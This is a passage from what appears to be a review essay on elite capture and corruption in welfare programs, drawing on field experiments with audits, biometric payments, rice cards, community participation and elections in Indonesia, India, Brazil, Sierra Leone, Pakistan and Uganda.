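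Capture was also greater in villages that received more program places than they had poor households. Leaders may look after the poor first and then take what is left, or they may find it easier to slip in a comfortable family when the program already covers families who aren't especially poor. Elections didn't reduce capture. If anything, in the insurance and rice programs, formal leaders had a larger advantage where villagers elected the village head than where the district government appointed one.

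Alatas and colleagues conclude that governments should worry less about capture by local elites and more about competent administration. That seems right for how households were chosen in the programs they studied. But their calculation leaves out rice that disappears on the way to the village and distributors who charge too much, and Raskin's recipients lost a great deal in these ways.

A more powerful elite would also change the answer. In the invented village used earlier, 10 elite households out of 100 had three times the usual political weight and took 25 percent of the budget instead of 10. Suppose they were also twice as rich as everyone else. By the same cube rule, money would be worth an eighth as much to them, and misdirecting 15 percent of the budget would waste about 13 percent of its value. The Indonesian loss was small because the leaders were few, took a small advantage and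 lived nearly as modestly as their neighbors. These conditions may not hold where the elite are landlords or hereditary chiefs.

### Chiefs and landowners with few rivals

Sierra Leone's chiefdoms are a good test of what happens when an elite faces little competition. In 1896 the British made paramount chiefs the sole local authority in the country's interior. A paramount chief rules for life, collects taxes, settles disputes and controls who can use land. A council made up mostly of local notables elects the chief, and only members of "ruling families" originally recognized by the colonial authorities can stand. Some chiefdoms have one or two such families and others have many more.

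Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2013), in *Chiefs*, reasoned that a chief with more rival families has to please more people to win and has more to fear from governing badly. In 2011 they interviewed elders in all 149 chiefdoms to count the ruling families in each. Chiefdoms with more families were better off. Going from the quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest families (1.8 on average) to the quarter with the most (7.7) raised literacy by about 7 percentage points, from a base of 37 percent. School attainment rose by a similar amount. The share of people working outside farming rose by 2.3 points, from about 11 percent, and children were healthier.

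Acemoglu and colleagues found no link between the number of ruling families in an area and how much tax the British thought it could pay in the 1890s, which is evidence against the idea that prosperous places simply produced more ruling families. The histories they collected suggest that the number often depended on chance, such as whether a family had a male heir or how many leaders an invading war party had. One way chiefs could be holding people back is by controlling land. Where there were fewer ruling families, chiefs had more say over who could farm or sell a plot, especially if the person was born elsewhere. The study shows that people do worse under chiefs with few rivals, and capture is the most natural explanation, but it doesn't measure how much the chiefs took.

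*Clientelism in Indian Villages* (Anderson, Francois and Kotwal, 2015) reports a survey of villages in rural Maharashtra, in western India, where large landowners are the powerful group. This minority undermined policies that would have moved income to the poor majority, even though elections were free, votes were counted fairly and most people voted.

One of these policies guaranteed poor people paid work on public projects. According to Mookherjee, the landowners discouraged poor villagers from taking it up, to keep wages low and laborers dependent on them. A laborer who can get a public job at a decent wage can turn down a bad offer, so a landowner with twenty laborers might have to pay all of them more. Anderson, Francois and colleagues (2015) discuss the same problem in *One Kind of Democracy*, in connection with India's national jobs program and its unspent money.

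The Maharashtra landowners gained when the program's money went unused, so they didn't need to take any of it. The methods that worked in Uganda and Indonesia would have missed this entirely, because no money would have disappeared between the capital and the village, and no landowner's relatives would have appeared on the list of workers. Yet the laborers could easily have been worse off than if a corrupt official had taken a tenth of their pay.

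More recent work on land suggests that one person's dominance is a greater danger than inequality itself. *Land Inequality in India* (2026), which uses data from 270,000 villages, finds that the relationship between land inequality and public goods is curved, with the decline in public goods coming in villages that a single landlord dominates. This is close to the Sierra Leonean result, and it qualifies Bardhan and Mookherjee's prediction that more inequality means more capture. Several large landowners may keep one another in check, or they may all want the same public goods, such as a road.

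### Why people trust the elites who hold them back

In Sierra Leone, people had a higher opinion of the chief's authority where there were fewer ruling families. They were also more likely to go to community meetings, join groups and work on projects together, which social scientists often treat as signs of a healthy society that can hold its leaders to account.

Acemoglu and colleagues think the chiefs had taken over the groups and meetings and shaped them into a means of controlling society. They asked one paramount chief whether he could influence how people voted in national elections, and he answered, "if I say left they go left". It is prudent for people living under a chief like that to attend the meetings.

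The respect may be sincere, however. If a village has only one powerful family, a villager who needs land, a loan or help with a hospital bill has no one else to ask, so it makes sense to stay on good terms with them. Mookherjee notes that the surveys in Maharashtra found the same pattern, with poor villagers expressing more trust in landowners where landholding was more unequal, possibly because they relied on them more in hard times.

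A patron can also help people deal with the government. Bhattacharya, Kar and Nandi (2016), in *Local institutional structure and clientelistic access to employment*, studied the national jobs program in three Indian states and found that clients of local patrons had better access to its work than other villagers. In the Maharashtra story, by contrast, patrons kept people out of public jobs. Laborers need the patron's goodwill in both cases, either because there is no public job to be had or because the patron is the way to get one.

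Satisfaction surveys can therefore mislead anyone trying to measure capture. High trust in a local leader may mean that he is honest, as it perhaps does for Indonesia's informal leaders, or that people fear the consequences of falling out with him. Asking what would happen to a villager who fell out with him helps distinguish the two.

### When competition brings clientelism instead

If dominance leads to elite capture, competition should reduce it. Researchers have found little capture in some places, including the Indian state of West Bengal. Bardhan and Mookherjee studied how village governments there distributed farm kits and subsidized credit, and found few signs that local elites were taking them.

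Politics still affected who received benefits, so poor families in some villages lost out even though no landlord gained. Mookherjee describes several studies of how the state's parties used benefits to win votes. After floods in 2013, the ruling party gave more public jobs to areas where it had narrowly won than to areas where it had narrowly lost. Earlier, the authorities had redrawn constituency boundaries, which put some villages into closer races. Among those villages, the ones where the ruling party controlled the council began to receive more benefits, and the ones where its rival did received less.

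Electoral competition may have done harm in Pakistan, where long-established political families hold many seats. Mookherjee reports a study by Malik, Mirza and Platteau, which found that these families' victories did more damage to local development where they faced stronger competition. If the families were simply capturing public money, a close race should have restrained them. Malik, Mirza and Platteau attribute the result to clientelism, which close races encourage and which holds back long-term development.

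A politician can give a job or a house to a supporter and withhold it from an opponent, but everyone can use a road. In West Bengal, voters rewarded politicians for public jobs and housing but not for roads or irrigation. Mookherjee also cites research from the Philippines, where villages that reported more vote-buying had worse health services.

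## Do audits, identity checks and fixed rules reduce capture?

A government that distrusts its local officials can check their work more closely or take some decisions away from them. Researchers have tested both approaches in large experiments, several covering millions of people. Checks usually reduced theft but did much less to reduce favoritism, because an official who can no longer steal may still choose who benefits.

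### Auditors and villagers on Java's roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared checks by the central government with checks by villagers in an experiment across 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national program, typically about US$8,800, which was more than its ordinary annual budget. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for its spending at three village meetings. Anyone could attend, but only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually did, most of them from the village elite.

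Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that the central audit agency would definitely inspect their project. In the other villages, the chance of an inspection was about 4 percent. The auditors would report their findings to an open village meeting.

A separate lottery decided which villages would get help monitoring the project themselves. Some received 300 or 500 written invitations to the accountability meetings. This matters in Java, where people consider it rude to attend a village meeting uninvited and the village head normally decides whom to invite. Others received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached.

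To measure theft, engineers dug holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals any. He then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with what the village claimed to have spent.

Audits reduced the missing share from 27.7 to 19.2 percent, so nearly a fifth of the money went missing even when officials knew that inspectors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, mostly faulty paperwork such as missing receipts, which might embarrass an official but would rarely support a prosecution. Audits worked best where the village head was up for re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6 percent went missing there.

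The auditors checked ledgers and roads but didn't ask who had got the jobs. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30 percent of households had any such work. Audits didn't lead to more hiring of villagers who were merely well connected, and officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs, which makes it less likely that officials just wanted workers they could rely on. Olken cautiously suggests that favoritism took the place of some of the theft.

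The invitations raised the number of ordinary villagers at the meetings by about 75 percent, but the missing share fell by at most 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Theft of wages fell by 14 to 22 percent of the wage bill. Theft of materials did not fall, and materials made up more than two-thirds of the cost of a road. Workers who came to a meeting had their own pay to defend, but the whole village would share the benefit of recovering a missing truckload of gravel, so each villager could leave the arguing to somebody else.

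The comment forms worked only when they bypassed local officials. The missing share fell by 5 to 9 percentage points in villages where schoolchildren took the forms home, but it didn't fall where neighborhood heads handed them out. The forms that went through the heads also came back with more favorable opinions of the project, even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently given them to people likely to approve.

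Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the experiment in another paper called *Monitoring Corruption* and found that participation greatly reduced missing funds in villages without an audit, but not where auditors were also coming. Villagers may have seen little point in confronting a neighbor if a professional would do it for them. Participation may therefore be more useful than Olken's averages suggest for governments that can't audit every village. The audits still paid for themselves, since each cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft.

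### Brazil's audit lottery

The villagers in Olken's study faced a one-time inspection. Olken warns that if the same auditors came every year, officials could get to know them and perhaps learn to bribe them. There is evidence on a longer-running audit program from Brazil.

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery, using the same machinery as the national money lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each selected town, checking a random selection of federally funded projects, and the audit agency published their reports online. By early 2015 auditors had visited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

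Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared Brazilian towns drawn in the same audit lottery. Corruption was 8 percent lower in towns that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. Both groups faced the same risk of another audit, so the 8 percent is what remained of the first audit's effect years later. Olken measured something different in Indonesia, the effect of knowing that an audit was coming, which reduced theft by about 30 percent.

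Avis and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the fall in corruption after audits to mayors' fear of legal consequences. A past audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 percent more likely. News of audits also spread. In towns with local media, each additional audit of a neighboring town reduced corruption by 7.5 percent.

Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested whether the threat of an audit reduces corruption. In 2009 the audit agency told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their chance of being audited from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. The share of audited purchasing money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points. Most of the drop came from purchases where the rules let officials restrict who could bid. Corruption was already less common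 in open auctions, and the higher audit risk made no difference there.

The threat of an audit did not improve health care. Patients still reported absent doctors and clinics that were closed during opening hours. Zamboni and Litschig argue that misconduct in clinics is harder to prove and carries a lighter punishment. An official who rigs a contract leaves documents behind and could go to prison, while clinic staff can dispute a patient's complaint and would at worst lose their jobs.

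It also did not change who received Bolsa Família, Brazil's cash program for poor families, but most recipients were already eligible, so there was little to correct. Zamboni and Litschig think this is because program managers and neighbors can easily see roughly what a family earns and how many children it has, so cheating is risky even without an audit. Audits therefore seem most useful where an accountant can uncover what officials hide from the public.

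Audits may also reach some officials and miss others. Ferrali and Kim find in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that the Brazilian audits helped remove corrupt politicians from office but did little about corrupt bureaucrats. Theft could also move elsewhere. *The Dark Side of the Contract* investigates whether nervous officials in audited towns buy less, leading some of their suppliers to seek contracts, and possibly pay bribes, in other towns.

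### Fingerprints and automatic payments in India

India's national jobs program promises every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Local officials record who has worked and for how long, which gives them two ways to steal. Suppose a laborer earns 100 rupees. The official can report 150 to the government, pay the laborer only 90 and keep the other 60. He can also claim wages for "ghosts", people who don't exist, or for real villagers who never worked and don't know they are listed.

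The state of Andhra Pradesh tried to stop this with biometric smartcards. Banks hired local women to pay workers in their own villages, using a machine that compared the worker's fingerprint with one stored on the card. Each worker also got a printed receipt. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) worked with the state government to randomize the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, received the system.

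After two years, workers' reported earnings from the program were 24 percent higher than in areas still waiting for the cards, though the government spent no more. The share of spending that leaked away was 41 percent lower, at roughly 18 percent instead of 31. Workers were also paid about a week sooner.

The share of households with work from the program also rose by 7 percentage points, from 42 percent. An official who had claimed wages in a villager's name now needed that villager's fingerprint to collect them. Since the villager had to be there to take the money, the official had a reason to get some work done in return.

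These gains came even though only about half of payments used the new system. Muralidharan and colleagues found that payments sped up for everyone in villages that switched, with or without a card, so the new payment agents probably caused that improvement. Leakage fell only among people who had cards. The estimated savings were more than nine times what the system cost to run, and 90 percent of the workers who used it preferred it to the old one. Other states might not do as well. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, an account of the research, notes that Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many states and put a lot of political effort into the project.

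In the state of Bihar, the government changed how money reached village councils instead of how workers collected it. Before the change, councils received wage money in advance. When it ran out, they asked for more without saying whom they had paid, and officials at two higher levels had to approve the request. Refilling a council's account took three months on average, and workers' names often appeared in the public database many months after the work.

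Under the reform, a council got wage money only by entering each worker's name and pay in a database, which triggered the transfer automatically. Auditors could then visit the listed workers while they still remembered the job. The officials in the middle no longer had any say in the transfer. This could have increased theft, because those officials had been demanding a share of what village officials stole, and a village official who keeps everything has more reason to steal.

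In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) found that the reform reduced theft in an area of 33 million people. (One of them had helped design the reform as a senior state official.) Spending on the program fell by 24 percent, but a separate household survey found no fall in the number of people employed, their wages or the projects they built. The share of single-worker households in the program's records that matched nobody in the census fell by 5 percent, and the median wealth disclosed by program officials was 14 percent lower than in other areas. Since the fall in invented households was small, most of the savings probably came from less padding of real people's hours.

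The experiment in Bihar lasted only seven months. Program officials lobbied hard against it, and they could argue that the reform was destroying the program because the only visible results so far were lower spending and slower payments to workers. The household survey results that would have countered this claim weren't ready. Workers had a reason to defend the smartcards, but Bihar's reform saved the government money and delayed workers' pay.

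Officials can also make a reform ineffective without ending it. Zamboni and Litschig describe an earlier Indian experiment in which an outside organization recorded whether nurses came to work. Attendance improved at first, but within eighteen months administrators had undermined the scheme so much that it had no effect.

In 2015, partly because of the full results from Bihar's reform, India's rural development ministry won approval for a similar system nationwide. Spending on wages fell by 19 percent in the year a district adopted it and was still lower several years later. This evidence is weaker than Bihar's because it shows mainly that spending fell, but it suggests that officials didn't quickly find a way around the new system.

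Mookherjee points out that both Indian reforms were meant to reduce theft, not elite capture or clientelism. If a village official has 100 jobs to give out, 20 might go to ghost workers, 20 to the official's relatives and supporters, and 60 to other villagers. A perfect fingerprint check would end the theft by eliminating the ghost workers. But if the budget stayed the same, the official would have 20 more jobs for real people and could give them all to relatives and supporters, doubling that group's jobs to 40. This is a real danger where work is scarce, as it was in the areas of Andhra Pradesh without smartcards, where fewer than 4 percent of workers said they could get a job from the program whenever they wanted one.

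### Replacing the official with a formula

Reducing favoritism requires taking the choice of recipients away from officials. Pakistan did this in its main cash program for poor families, the Benazir Income Support Programme. Elected politicians originally chose the households. Foreign donors then made a new selection system a condition of their aid, and the government built a national database of household assets and used a proxy means test to decide who qualified.

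*Imposing institutions* (Haseeb and Vyborny 2016) reports that when politicians chose who benefited, households in the villages of winning politicians were three to five times as likely to benefit. Haseeb and Vyborny measured the reform's effect by comparing households from the same village and clan as a winning candidate with similar households connected to a losing one. A later version of the study, *Data, discretion and institutional capacity* (2020), reports that favoritism fell, less money went to wealthy households, and the reform's benefits were worth seven times its costs. Mookherjee adds that setting it up cost less than 2 percent of what the program paid out in 2016. People's opinion of such programs also improved, most of all in constituencies that had supported the opposition.

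Indonesia later stopped having village officials handle the rice at all, a much bigger step than sending households cards that stated what they were owed. In randomly selected districts, poor households got electronic vouchers that they could exchange for rice and eggs at private shops and other agents. The experiment covered 3.4 million households in 105 districts, according to J-PAL's *The Impacts of In-kind Food Transfers versus Electronic Vouchers on Poverty Reduction*.

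In *Electronic Food Vouchers*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues found that households that still received benefits got about 45 percent more than under the old system, and that poverty fell by 20 percent among households that had been in the poorest 15 percent. An earlier version, *Food vs. Food Stamps* (2021), reports that administrative costs fell but overall leakage from the program did not. The gain seems to have come from giving full portions to poor families instead of spreading the food across the village. This is almost the reverse of what happened in India, where the reforms cut theft but did not change how recipients were chosen.

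It isn't clear how much of the improvement in Indonesia came from the formula, because the government introduced vouchers and removed village officials at the same time. Mookherjee considers the Indonesian and Pakistani reforms the most effective of those he reviews, but notes that they are the only two of their kind with good evidence.

Rules that constrain only some decisions have worked less well. In an experiment that Mookherjee describes, county councillors in rural Kenya favored their own wards when they decided where to put water projects. A rule requiring equal treatment of all wards greatly reduced this bias. But the councillors then wanted more control over how projects were managed within each ward, possibly to collect bribes from water users.

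In West Bengal, Mookherjee and the economist Anusha Nath estimated that the poor would do slightly worse if a formula set each village's grant and local officials still chose the households. The formula's measures of need, such as literacy and remoteness, did not predict well which villages were poor. Higher officials also already had a political reason to send money to poor areas, because votes there were cheaper to win. Replacing clientelism with a formula can therefore hurt the poor if the clientelism had favored them.

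When politicians lose control over benefits to individuals, their other decisions may change too. Mookherjee cites research from Brazil showing that municipalities spent a larger share of their budgets on health and education after Bolsa Família arrived. Mayors who can't win votes by giving cash to individual families have more reason to try to win them with clinics and schools.

### Eligible people whom the new systems miss

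Identity checks can turn away the people they are meant to protect. In Andhra Pradesh, workers without a smartcard could still collect their wages in cash against a paper list. This left a loophole for theft, but nobody had to go unpaid for lack of a card. India was less careful when it linked Aadhaar, its national identity system, to subsidized food rations. Mookherjee reports that some people lost their rations because they had no Aadhaar card and others had to pay more for transport to collect them. Manual workers, widows and old people had the most trouble, and a later randomized trial by Muralidharan and colleagues confirmed the problem.

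Sending money straight to bank accounts excludes people without one. Six years after India began a campaign to give everyone an affordable account, researchers estimated that 23 percent of poor women still had no bank account. People who move for work can also miss benefits tied to their home village, as many Indian migrants did when they lost their city jobs because of Covid-19.

A payment to the right person can still end up under someone else's control. *From Forms to Functions* (Moazzam, 2025) describes a woman in Lahore, Pakistan, whose payment alert from the Benazir program goes to her husband's phone, so he sees it first. At the port of Karachi, traders now clear customs through a polished website, but officials still have discretion, which has moved "from paper to screen".

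Local leaders with discretion can help people hit by sudden misfortunes that formulas miss. Mookherjee describes a study of chiefs in Malawi who distributed food aid and subsidized farm supplies. The chiefs missed many poor people, as a proxy means test would have, and they made larger errors on average. They were also more likely to give food subsidies to their relatives. But they gave more than the formula would have to families hit by drought, floods, crop disease or the death of their cattle, which worked as a kind of insurance for those families.

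But local people don't always know who is in trouble. In a study of 300 households in central Java, neighbors' rankings of who was consuming little that week were only weakly correlated with what the households themselves reported (0.16). Neighbors did better on assets (0.45), but a government survey can count assets too. The case for local discretion is strongest for misfortunes that everyone can see, such as a flood. A government could use a formula for regular payments and leave villages a small fund for emergencies, which would limit how much a chief could give to relatives.

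### What the center does with its new power

All of these remedies reduce local officials' power by shifting some of it to someone higher up. A local official who favors relatives can misdirect one village's benefits, but whoever controls a national database and its formula can change who qualifies across the whole country. The politicians in charge also have to win elections, which can give them a reason to do so.

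According to Mookherjee's review, India's ruling party has tried since 2014 to cut funding for programs run by state and local governments. These include the national jobs program, which seemed to win votes for rival parties in the states they governed. The ruling party also introduced welfare programs that voters associate with the central government, and these raised its share of the vote. The technology that stops a village official from listing fake workers also makes it easier for a national party to pay voters directly and take the credit.

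In China, village elections in the 1980s and 1990s brought in leaders who did more of what villagers wanted, including enforcing the one-child policy less strictly. After 2000 the government in Beijing became better at monitoring these leaders and used this to reduce their independence. Closer supervision made them more obedient to Beijing, which in this case meant less responsive to the villagers who had elected them.

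Moving power to local governments doesn't necessarily protect people from the center. Authoritarian rulers in Pakistan set up local governments to hand out patronage directly and bypass elected regional leaders who opposed them.

Some designs limit what the national government can do. A government that picks its audit targets freely can send auditors only to towns that its opponents run, and the same risk would arise if it audited AI companies. Brazil chooses towns by public lottery, which makes this much harder. A published formula gives similar protection if the government can't quietly change the weights before an election. But a government has to be willing to accept these limits. Pakistan's politicians gave up choosing who got the money only after foreign donors insisted, and a government that doesn't depend on aid may face no such pressure.

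## Do information, elections and participation reduce capture?

Audits, identity checks and formulas depend on someone at the center who wants local officials to behave. Other remedies rely on the people who lose from capture, who already know whether the rice came or the clinic opened and have a strong reason to care. Governments and donors have tried publishing what people are due, inviting them to meetings, letting them vote officials out and giving them another supplier.

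### Uganda's newspaper campaign

After the 1996 survey showed that most of Uganda's school grants were not reaching schools, the government began printing each month's transfers to the districts in national newspapers and their local-language editions. A head teacher who read that the district had its money could ask for the school's share. Reinikka and Svensson's *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* reports on a second survey of the same schools, conducted in 2002. The average school received less than a quarter of its grant in 1995 and 82 percent in 2001.

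The result became famous, and some accounts credited newspapers with the whole improvement. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, points out that much else had also changed. In 1997 the government abolished school fees, and both enrollment and the grant per pupil almost doubled. The government also stopped sending districts a lump sum that they didn't have to account for, and paid the school grant into a separate account. The aid donor USAID required three-quarters of schools to receive at least half of their grants.

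To isolate the effect of the newspapers, Reinikka and Svensson compared schools at different distances from a newspaper outlet. Head teachers near an outlet knew more about the grant's formula and timing, and their schools gained more. According to Hubbard, the share of the grant reaching schools with access to newspapers rose by about 14 percentage points more than at other schools. Schools with access had no such advantage between 1991 and 1995, before the campaign.

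Fourteen points is a large effect, but it is only about a quarter of the total rise. The estimate may be too low, because a district official who couldn't tell which head teachers had seen the paper would have had reason to pay all of them, so schools far from an outlet could also have benefited. Reinikka and Svensson once estimated, using assumptions of this kind, that the campaign explained nearly three-quarters of the improvement. They later dropped the figure, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions.

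Hubbard also looks at how much money officials kept. They diverted about 6 billion shillings out of 8 billion in 1995, and about 7 billion out of 39 billion in 2001. After inflation, the amount diverted fell by only 12 percent. This comparison understates the improvement a little, because officials would have taken about 30 billion in 2001 if they had kept taking their old share. But it suggests that they gave up very little of what they already had, and mainly failed to capture the new money. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Combating Corruption in Uganda or Merely Displacing it* (2015) raises the possibility that they may also have made up for lost opportunities by taking money from other budgets.

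Kuecken and Valfort (2015), in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, reanalyzed the data and confirmed that the campaign reduced capture. They found a positive effect on enrollment only when they used a more accurate measure, and they could not support the original claim that pupils learned more.

The effect may also have faded. Hubbard cites reports that interest in the published figures fell after a few years, that parents had less reason to check a school's books once they stopped paying fees, and that people who complained in very poor communities could be bought off.

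### How a card changes the bargain

Indonesia's experiment with rice cards provides clearer evidence, because the government chose the villages at random. In 2012 it mailed cards to eligible households in 378 of 572 villages. Each card gave the household's name and stated that the household could buy 15 kilograms of rice a month through Raskin, the subsidized rice program.

Banerjee and colleagues found that eligible households in those villages received 26 percent more subsidy, while ineligible households received no less, so the extra must have come from rice that used to go missing. An earlier version of the study, *The Power of Transparency* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2015), estimates that missing rice fell by 36 percent. These gains came even though many cards never arrived. Eligible households in the chosen villages were only 30 percentage points more likely to have a card than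 those elsewhere.

Banerjee and colleagues explain the result with a bargaining model much like the one Reinikka and Svensson used for Uganda's school grants. A household offered X kilograms of rice complains to a higher authority only if Y − C is greater than X, where C is the cost of complaining and Y is the chance that the household is eligible, multiplied by the amount it thinks it would then receive. The village head roughly knows what people believe and could lose the job if too many of them complain.

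Suppose a household thinks it has an even chance of being on the list and that listed households get 10 kilograms, so its Y is 5. If it would give up 2 kilograms to avoid complaining, it will accept any offer of 3 kilograms or more. A card shows the household that it is listed and that the amount is 15 kilograms. If the household also trusts the higher authority to enforce the rule, its Y rises to 15, and the head must offer at least 13 kilograms to avoid a complaint, so the household gains without having to complain.

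Banerjee and colleagues could not rule out in advance that the cards would leave even the people who got them worse off. In the model, if many people become more willing to complain, the head's job becomes less secure, and a head who expects to lose it soon has less reason to keep anyone happy. In practice, villagers who bought rice complained less after the cards were distributed, while complaints from people who got no rice rose by about a third.

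The government also tried different versions of the cards. Printing the official price on them more than doubled the gain, according to J-PAL's *Improving the Transparency and Delivery of a Subsidized Rice Program in Indonesia*. Although these cards showed the price, households gained by getting more rice, not by paying less for it. They seem to have used the printed price to bargain with the village head, who may find it easier to give one household extra rice than to charge it less than its neighbors.

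In other villages, a facilitator put up posters listing the eligible households and played an announcement over the mosque loudspeaker. This doubled the gain from the cards. People learned their own rights and learned that their neighbors knew theirs too. A village head can retaliate more easily against one complainer than against many. Organized protests also became more common in these villages.

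Two more variations help explain why the cards worked. In some villages the government sent cards only to the poorest third of eligible households. They gained as much as cardholders elsewhere, but eligible neighbors without cards gained nothing, even though the village head had the full list. In other villages the cards had monthly coupons, which the head was supposed to collect and send to the central government as proof that the right people had bought the rice. The coupons strengthened the heads, who used them to turn away ineligible households without giving eligible ones any more, so more rice went missing than with cards alone.

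General information about a program has much less effect. In a related experiment in the same villages, a facilitator explained Raskin to residents and helped them set up a committee to monitor it, but J-PAL reports no effect on the price or quality of the rice. Banerjee and colleagues also cite a trial in India in which a 25-minute video about the national jobs program increased villagers' knowledge of the program but did not increase what they received from it.

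The Indonesian government was impressed enough by the rice cards to send a new card to 15.5 million households in 2013. This card covered several programs, but the publicity focused on a temporary cash payment. When researchers surveyed the study villages soon afterwards, 99 percent of recipients said the new card was used for the cash payment, and 1 percent said rice.

### Better infrastructure under the same leaders

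Donors have put far more money into participation than into cards or newspapers. The World Bank alone committed almost $85 billion in a decade to projects that involve communities in choosing and running their own development. In *Localizing Development*, Mansuri and Rao (2013) reviewed almost 500 studies of such projects and of decentralization. They concluded that involving communities modestly improves the quality of infrastructure but does little to spread power.

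The people who take part tend to be male, and to be richer, better educated, better connected, and of higher caste or status than those who don't. A laborer who spends an afternoon at a meeting can lose half a day's pay. Large grants make exclusion more likely because they attract better-off residents. Many projects also ask villagers to pay part of the cost to prove their commitment, which tends to shut out the poorest. The wishes villagers express can also be unreliable, because villagers often tell a project's facilitators what they think the facilitators want to hear.

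Sierra Leone was a hard test for participation, because its paramount chiefs rule for life. Between 2005 and 2009, a government project called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio) worked in 118 communities chosen at random from 236. Each community received about $5,000 in grants, or roughly $100 per household, and six months of help from facilitators. The villagers formed a development committee that had to include women and young men. The committee managed small projects such as latrines, community centers and cement floors for drying crops.

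Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011), in *Reshaping Institutions*, found that GoBifo improved public goods and the local economy but did not lastingly change how communities made decisions or how much women took part. They had committed to a plan of analysis before seeing the data. They show that if they had instead chosen among their many measures afterwards, they could have wrongly reported either that aid strengthened village institutions or that it damaged them.

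Some critics replied that institutions change slowly and that four years was too short. *Long Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up survey from 2016, eleven years after the project began. Two-thirds of the gain in infrastructure and economic activity had lasted, leaving a gain of 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a typical community from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The gain in local institutions was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move it to about the 52nd. Policymakers in Sierra Leone had predicted a gain about four times as large. The 2016 survey relied on local leaders and direct observation, so it may have missed changes that ordinary households would have reported.

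The researchers also watched the communities make a real decision. District councils were offering $2,500 grants for the best project proposals, and a field team asked each community to nominate five people to lead its bid. The team then recorded, without intervening, who spoke and how much influence the leaders had. Communities that had taken part in GoBifo took longer to agree on their nominees but otherwise behaved much like the rest.

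Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023) found in *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* that publicly encouraging communities to hand the proposal to their most skilled members led to better results in the competition than leaving the work to the chief. Efforts to broaden participation were largely ineffective. Encouraging delegation is therefore a way to improve a village's results without reducing the chief's power.

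Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme had villages elect development councils and gave them money for small projects. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2015), in *The National Solidarity Programme*, compared 250 villages that joined in 2007 with 250 that had to wait. The program improved access to drinking water and electricity, acceptance of democratic procedures, and attitudes toward women. Its effects on material living standards and opinions of the government were weaker or didn't last. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Economic, Political, and Social Outcomes of Community-Driven Development*, one of the researchers argues that long-term success probably depends on the government continuing to fund the councils and work with them.

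Higher attendance at a meeting doesn't necessarily bring its decisions closer to what citizens ask for, either. Sheely (2015) studied an experiment in Kenya in which an environmental organization persuaded many more people to attend a local planning meeting. The final plan was no more likely to include the projects that citizens or the organization asked for. It departed from their requests in different ways than before, which suggests the people in control adapted to the larger turnout.

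### Elections and reserved seats

Elections let people remove a leader, which public meetings usually don't. Mansuri and Rao find that elections, though flawed, are a clearer way to punish greedy or unpopular leaders than public discussion. Myerson (2021) uses a model in *Local agency costs of political centralization* to explain why local residents themselves need the power to remove a leader.

In the model, a local official receives a budget for services such as roads and courts, and can secretly pocket some of it. Nobody sees what the official spends, but each resident knows whether their own business succeeded this year, which is more likely when services are good. Suppose residents vote to keep the official if their business succeeded and to dismiss the official if it failed. A single vote is weak evidence of how the official used the budget, because a business can fail through bad luck,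 but luck largely averages out in a big enough town. The standard deviation of the share of businesses that succeed is at most 10 percentage points in a town of 25 businesses and 2.5 points in a town of 400. The overall vote therefore reflects fairly accurately whether the official spent the budget on services, and an official who wants to stay in office has to spend it properly.

A national ruler who appoints the official could ask residents the same question, and Myerson assumes that asking costs nothing. But the ruler may not want to act on the answer. If an official steals 100 and passes 40 up to the ruler, the ruler may prefer that official to an honest one. Myerson quotes a 1983 report on local government in Botswana that similarly explained officials' neglect of villages: "Villagers hire, evaluate, promote, and fire no one."

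Evidence from China fits this account. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues, cited by Myerson, found that villages spent significantly more on public goods after they began to elect their leaders. But in Indonesia, elected village heads favored their own families at least as much as appointed heads did. The difference may be due to what voters could observe, since residents in Myerson's model know how their own businesses did, while most Raskin households didn't know what they were owed.

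Elections can also leave out groups that rarely win office. Since 1993, India's constitution has reserved for women a third of village council seats and a third of the posts of council head. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied West Bengal and Rajasthan, where the councils that must have a woman as head are chosen almost at random. These councils invested more in what local women had asked for, especially drinking water.

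Mansuri and Rao find broadly positive effects across the research on Indian quotas. Women who have held a reserved seat are more likely to run for an open one later, and quotas can weaken the belief that women make poor leaders, though only if they last long enough for people to get used to them. Sierra Leone's project also reserved places for women on its village committees, but this had much less effect. A likely reason, according to Mansuri and Rao, is that elected councils usually have a legal mandate and will still be there in ten years, so politicians have to adjust to them, while a powerful family can wait for an aid project to end.

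### What citizens need in order to act

Citizens have restrained officials most successfully when they had a specific entitlement, a loss they could see and someone able to punish the official.

An entitlement is specific if a household or school can put a number on it, such as 15 kilograms of rice a month or a fixed sum per pupil. A say in the village plan can't be measured this way, so Kenyans whose preferred project wasn't in the final plan could not show that anyone had cheated them.

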